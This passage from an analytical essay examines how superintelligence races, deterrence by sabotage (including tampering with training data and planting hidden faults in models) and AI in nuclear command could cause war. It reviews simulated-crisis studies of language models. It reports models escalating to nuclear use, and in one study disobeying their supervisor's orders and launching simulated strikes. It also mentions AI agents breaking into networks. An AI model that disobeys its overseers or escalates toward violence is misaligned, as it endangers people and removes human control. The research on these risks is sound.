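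The trap applies only to people who hold both assumptions. A government that wants AI for economic growth or a modest military edge need not believe that superintelligence would be decisive, and its rivals would have less to fear from it. Katzke and Futerman accept this distinction. But a rival has to guess which kind of project it faces, and American statements can lead it to assume the worst. In a 2024 essay, for example, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he wanted democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

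### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (*Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025) see the same danger but hope it can keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt formerly led Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, a company with Pentagon contracts. They expect states to deter each other from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could attack without being destroyed.

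They rank the possible attacks from least to most escalatory. A state would begin by spying on a rival's developers. It could then secretly sabotage the project by having insiders tamper with the training data or hackers make the chips fail more often. Next, it would openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power stations, and then attack the same targets physically. Finally, it would threaten targets unrelated to AI.

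Hendrycks and colleagues think that a state could not protect its project from a determined rival. No defence can reliably stop hypersonic missiles from hitting a data centre above ground. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the rival could interfere during construction. They conclude that this form of deterrence already exists by default.

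To make it safer, they also want states to tell each other what they would do at each step, and to put large data centres far from cities. Better cyberweapons would make missiles less necessary. Inspections could distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only run consumer services, and AI inspectors might check a site without revealing its secrets to people. They also want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that each remained vulnerable.

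Delaney says that supporters of the scheme should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can watch a project and attack it without missiles. This conflicts with the best argument for putting AI under state control, which is that a state can protect it from theft. A network that Chinese intelligence can enter may also be open to criminals, whom Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep out.

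Delaney has collected the main objections from researchers at the RAND Corporation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and his own Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, together with replies to them.

One objection is that progress towards superintelligence, unlike a nuclear launch, has no clear point at which a rival must act, because a developer can add chips and automate its research a little at a time. Chinese officials might also doubt that language models could lead to superintelligence, or they might steal accurate information about an American project and still fail to predict its effects. The reply is that vague threats can deter too. Russia does not know which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is probably more careful because one might. A state could also make its limits clearer by starting with small attacks. This reply is reasonable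 for a slow build-up but helps little if progress suddenly speeds up.

Sabotage might also fail, because a developer could spread its training over many sites or move it underground. But AI computing is still concentrated in a few places, and moving it would take time that the rival could use to catch up. A rival might also plant hidden faults in a model, or just claim to have done so, which might make the developer hesitate to use the model for military work.

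Secret sabotage may also delay a project without deterring anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong by themselves, which would help to hide an attack, but a developer that mistakes sabotage for bad luck will try again. Another problem is that tampering with a model's parameters could produce a system that is less reliable but still powerful, which would increase the risk of losing control.

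The most serious objection is that nuclear states have avoided major direct wars with each other, and China would have good reason to fear how the United States might respond to missiles on its territory. Supporters reply that strategic thinking can change quickly, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s. That example shows such a change is possible, but not that it is likely. Cyberattacks are easier to imagine because states already carry them out.

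Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he puts the chance that China would attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months at 60%. If that happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Together, his estimates imply about a 25% chance that all three would happen.

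The same figures imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China would carry out such attacks and the United States would not back down. The conflict might stay limited and not become a nuclear war, but 17% is high for an outcome the scheme is supposed to prevent. Delaney notes that the steps are also linked, because China is less likely to attack if it expects strong retaliation.

Sabotage would be easier to tolerate if the attacker also restrained its own AI development. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack American projects, it would probably agree to limit its own. Without such an agreement, Americans would see the attacks as an attempt to win the race, and their government would have more reason to retaliate.

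Accidents could also set off this kind of conflict. If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese laboratory during a tense period, China might reasonably suspect the first stage of a sabotage campaign. The more openly states had prepared for sabotage, the harder it would be to convince China that the break-in was an accident.

### Would a short lag calm rivals or alarm them?

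A state has less reason to risk a war if it expects to catch up within months, whether by copying the leader, stealing from it or waiting for its own researchers to succeed. Delaney gives this as one reason for doubting that China would attack, and Katzke and Futerman allow that a rival might hold back in a similar case.

A short lag reassures the trailing state only if the leader would need longer than that to turn its AI into dominance. Suppose China trails by four to nine months. If it accepts pimpale's estimate that preparing a disarming strike would take two to five years, it can wait. If it believes the leader could go from human-level AI to decisive weapons in three months, the same lag is alarming, because China would still be behind when the weapons were ready.

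China's present lag therefore probably makes a preventive attack less likely. Tighter export controls and greater secrecy could weaken this effect by making China less confident of catching up, even if they also gave the United States more time to work on safety. Russia may be a greater danger than China. Delaney observes that Russia cannot compete in AI by other means, so it has less to lose if everyone's progress stops.

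The speed of progress also affects whether a rival would have time to attack. A very fast transition might finish before anyone noticed, while a slow one would let rivals keep up. Delaney thinks a transition lasting months to years would give China enough time to notice and respond. An attack is most likely in that middle range, if China expects the final advantage to be large.

### Language models in simulated crises

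AI could also make an ordinary crisis worse. Armed forces want it in their command systems because it can sort information faster than their staff can. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2022 Pentagon strategy to link all the American services in one network and use AI to analyse what its sensors collect. One of the strategy's five priorities is to include nuclear command and communications.

Researchers have tested how language models behave in crises by having them play a leader or adviser. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run imaginary countries that could trade, negotiate, invade or use nuclear weapons. According to Fujimoto and Benz, all five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, but peaceful actions were more common and nuclear attacks were rare. In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models, some of which disobeyed their supervisor's orders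 and launched simulated nuclear strikes.

These models are now old, and later experiments are more detailed. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced their own, and then secretly chose their actual move. Their options ran from surrender to full-scale nuclear war. A random accident sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

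Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of the game against itself. The table shows how many times it reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signals, such as alerts | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | Full-scale nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

Both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of the games, but a signal falls well short of an attack. The accident rule caused both of GPT-5.2's full-scale wars, though GPT-5.2 had already selected extreme options. Accidents may also explain some of the other nuclear attacks, since 86% of the games had at least one accident. Gemini selected full-scale war itself rather than reaching it through an accident.

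Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. Of the six sides it played without a deadline, one used tactical nuclear weapons, while all eight it played with a deadline did. Payne concedes that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. But the result suggests that a model that looks cautious in one test can look reckless in another.

The models never gave ground, even when they were losing, although their options included eight ways to do so, from a minor concession to complete surrender. Nuclear threats and attacks worked poorly. Across 268 cases, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time.

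The language a model reasons in can also affect whether it recommends a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy a defenceless opponent. Launching always won and never brought retaliation, and the instructions did not mention civilians or ethics. When the country was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised the English figure to 93%, while an instruction to reason in Japanese about the same English text gave 37%. Five other models recommended launching in most runs whatever the language.

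The largest study is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI. It has 151 scenarios, about half of them crises and the rest decisions about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. By changing the country and the wording, the researchers made 9,514 questions, and they asked eight models each question five times.

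Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers in the crises recommended a nuclear threat or attack. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended an attack in fewer than 2% of its answers. The rate depended heavily on which country the models advised, averaging 31% for North Korea and about 10% for the United States. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in policy. For example, a quarter of the answers for China in a smaller follow-up test mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

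The models often gave inconsistent advice. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once might see a confident recommendation and not learn that asking again would have produced a different one. Consistency didn't guarantee restraint either, since the most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, recommended nuclear attack most often.

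GPT-5.2 was tested in all three of these 2026 studies. It launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs under every condition, used tactical nuclear weapons for 9 of the 14 sides it played in Payne's games, and recommended a nuclear attack in fewer than 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues' crisis questions. The rate evidently depends at least as much on the test as on the model. Touchent removed every practical reason not to launch. Payne told the models to play national leaders, one of them a risk-taker, in a contest with a winner. Jensen and colleagues asked for advice on a single decision.

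We therefore can't infer from any of these figures how likely a real model is to recommend nuclear war. Jensen and colleagues did not put their questions to human experts, so nobody knows whether people would have threatened less often. In an earlier simulation of a war between the United States and China that did include experts, language models could be more aggressive than the experts. Fixed options may also distort the results. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and proposed conditional cooperation in all 14.

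The games are still useful warnings about how armed forces might use such systems. They show that small changes in wording, a deadline or a second attempt can change a model's advice. They provide little evidence on whether military training makes a model more warlike, because the researchers tested ordinary commercial models.

### AI near nuclear command

AI could influence a nuclear decision without having the authority to launch weapons. It might select which radar signals reach an officer, estimate whether an attack is under way, or draw up the options for a president. If it made a mistake at an early stage, everyone later in the process would be working from false information.

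American early-warning systems had 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week, and people had to check each one (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026, *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*). An AI that correctly dismissed 99.9% of them would still have been wrong about one. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more. An AI might have reached the same conclusion, or it might have treated the warning as real.

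Speed could make such mistakes worse. If one side's AI can plan an attack in minutes, the other may feel it has to decide just as quickly. A government might even see an advantage in giving up some control. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that people may find a nuclear threat more believable when an automated system backs it, because leaders would find it harder to back down. Automation would make the threat more effective, but it would also make an accidental war more likely.

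The same shortage of time is also an argument for using AI. A system that compared data from many sensors within seconds could give a president more minutes to think. It could also catch errors a tired officer would miss and show leaders peaceful options their staff had overlooked.

Better information could prevent some wars. In a 1995 article, James Fearon argued that states sometimes fight because they disagree about who would win and have reasons to hide what they know. If both sides had accurate forecasts, they might settle without fighting, on terms close to the likely result. But each government would have to trust its own forecast and believe that its rival's was similar, and both would still have reasons to bluff.

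Accurate predictions can also be dangerous. A state that saw convincing evidence that a rival would soon be much stronger would have a reason to attack at once. AI is therefore more likely to keep the peace by detecting false alarms, which both sides want to identify, than by predicting changes in the balance of power.

### Smaller wars

Wars between smaller powers can also bring AI into the armed forces of larger ones. The war in Ukraine has cut the development time of some weapons from years to months, according to Kempkey and colleagues. By 2024 a Ukrainian system called Avengers was flagging about 12,000 Russian targets a week in drone footage. Russia, China, Iran and North Korea now share lessons and parts. China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones. Iran uses what it learns in Ukraine to improve weapons that it later gives to groups in the Middle East.

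Kempkey and colleagues consider it close to certain that such wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. They are much less sure that this makes war between great powers more likely, and they are right to separate the two claims. In Ukraine, cheap drones have inflicted extremely heavy losses on massed tank attacks, and if AI continues to help defenders, states may have less to gain from attacking. Arms races do not reliably cause wars, although they are more dangerous between established rivals such as the United States and China.

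A smaller war might also draw great powers in directly. For example, an autonomous boat in the South China Sea might mistake a Philippine ship for a threat, and the United States has a treaty obligation to defend the Philippines. During the Cold War, the superpowers backed opposite sides in dozens of conflicts without going to open war with each other. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this partly to leaders having hours to decide and reliable ways to talk. Secrecy also helped, as when Soviet pilots fought Americans over Korea and both governments kept quiet about it. Machines that react in seconds and sensors that record everything could weaken all three protections.

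On the other hand, a government may find it easier to stay calm when it loses a machine than when it loses people. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the strike would have killed about 150 people and the drone had carried nobody. The same reasoning could tempt states to send drones where they would not risk a pilot, so incidents might become more frequent but less serious.

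### Existing restraints

Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear states have promised, in varying words, to leave any decision to use nuclear weapons to people. Israel and North Korea have not. The United States and China made the commitment together in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru. These promises cover only the final decision, so states can still use AI for warnings, intelligence and planning. No inspections check whether states comply, and a president could approve an AI's recommendation after two minutes without technically breaking the promise.

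Other limits on nuclear weapons have weakened at the same time. Fujimoto and Benz report that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. A mistaken warning would now reach governments that exchange less information about each other's forces than when the treaty worked properly.

Work at the United Nations has concentrated on autonomous weapons. A group of government experts has discussed them in Geneva since 2017, and its latest mandate was to prepare elements of a possible agreement for a review conference in November 2026. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had asked states to agree a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Most states favour more talks. In December 2024, 166 voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. But the Geneva group works by consensus,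 so any military power can block an agreement. A ban on weapons that choose their own targets would also leave out most of the systems that could mislead a leader in a nuclear crisis.

The newest restraint is between the two leading AI powers. After Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", which suggests Beijing may be less willing to make superintelligence the main subject.

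The incident channel could be the more useful part, because it requires very little trust. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network, Washington could tell Beijing before it concluded that sabotage had begun. But Washington would have to know about the break-in first, and in 2026 the companies themselves sometimes took months to notice. Somebody in Beijing would also have to answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.
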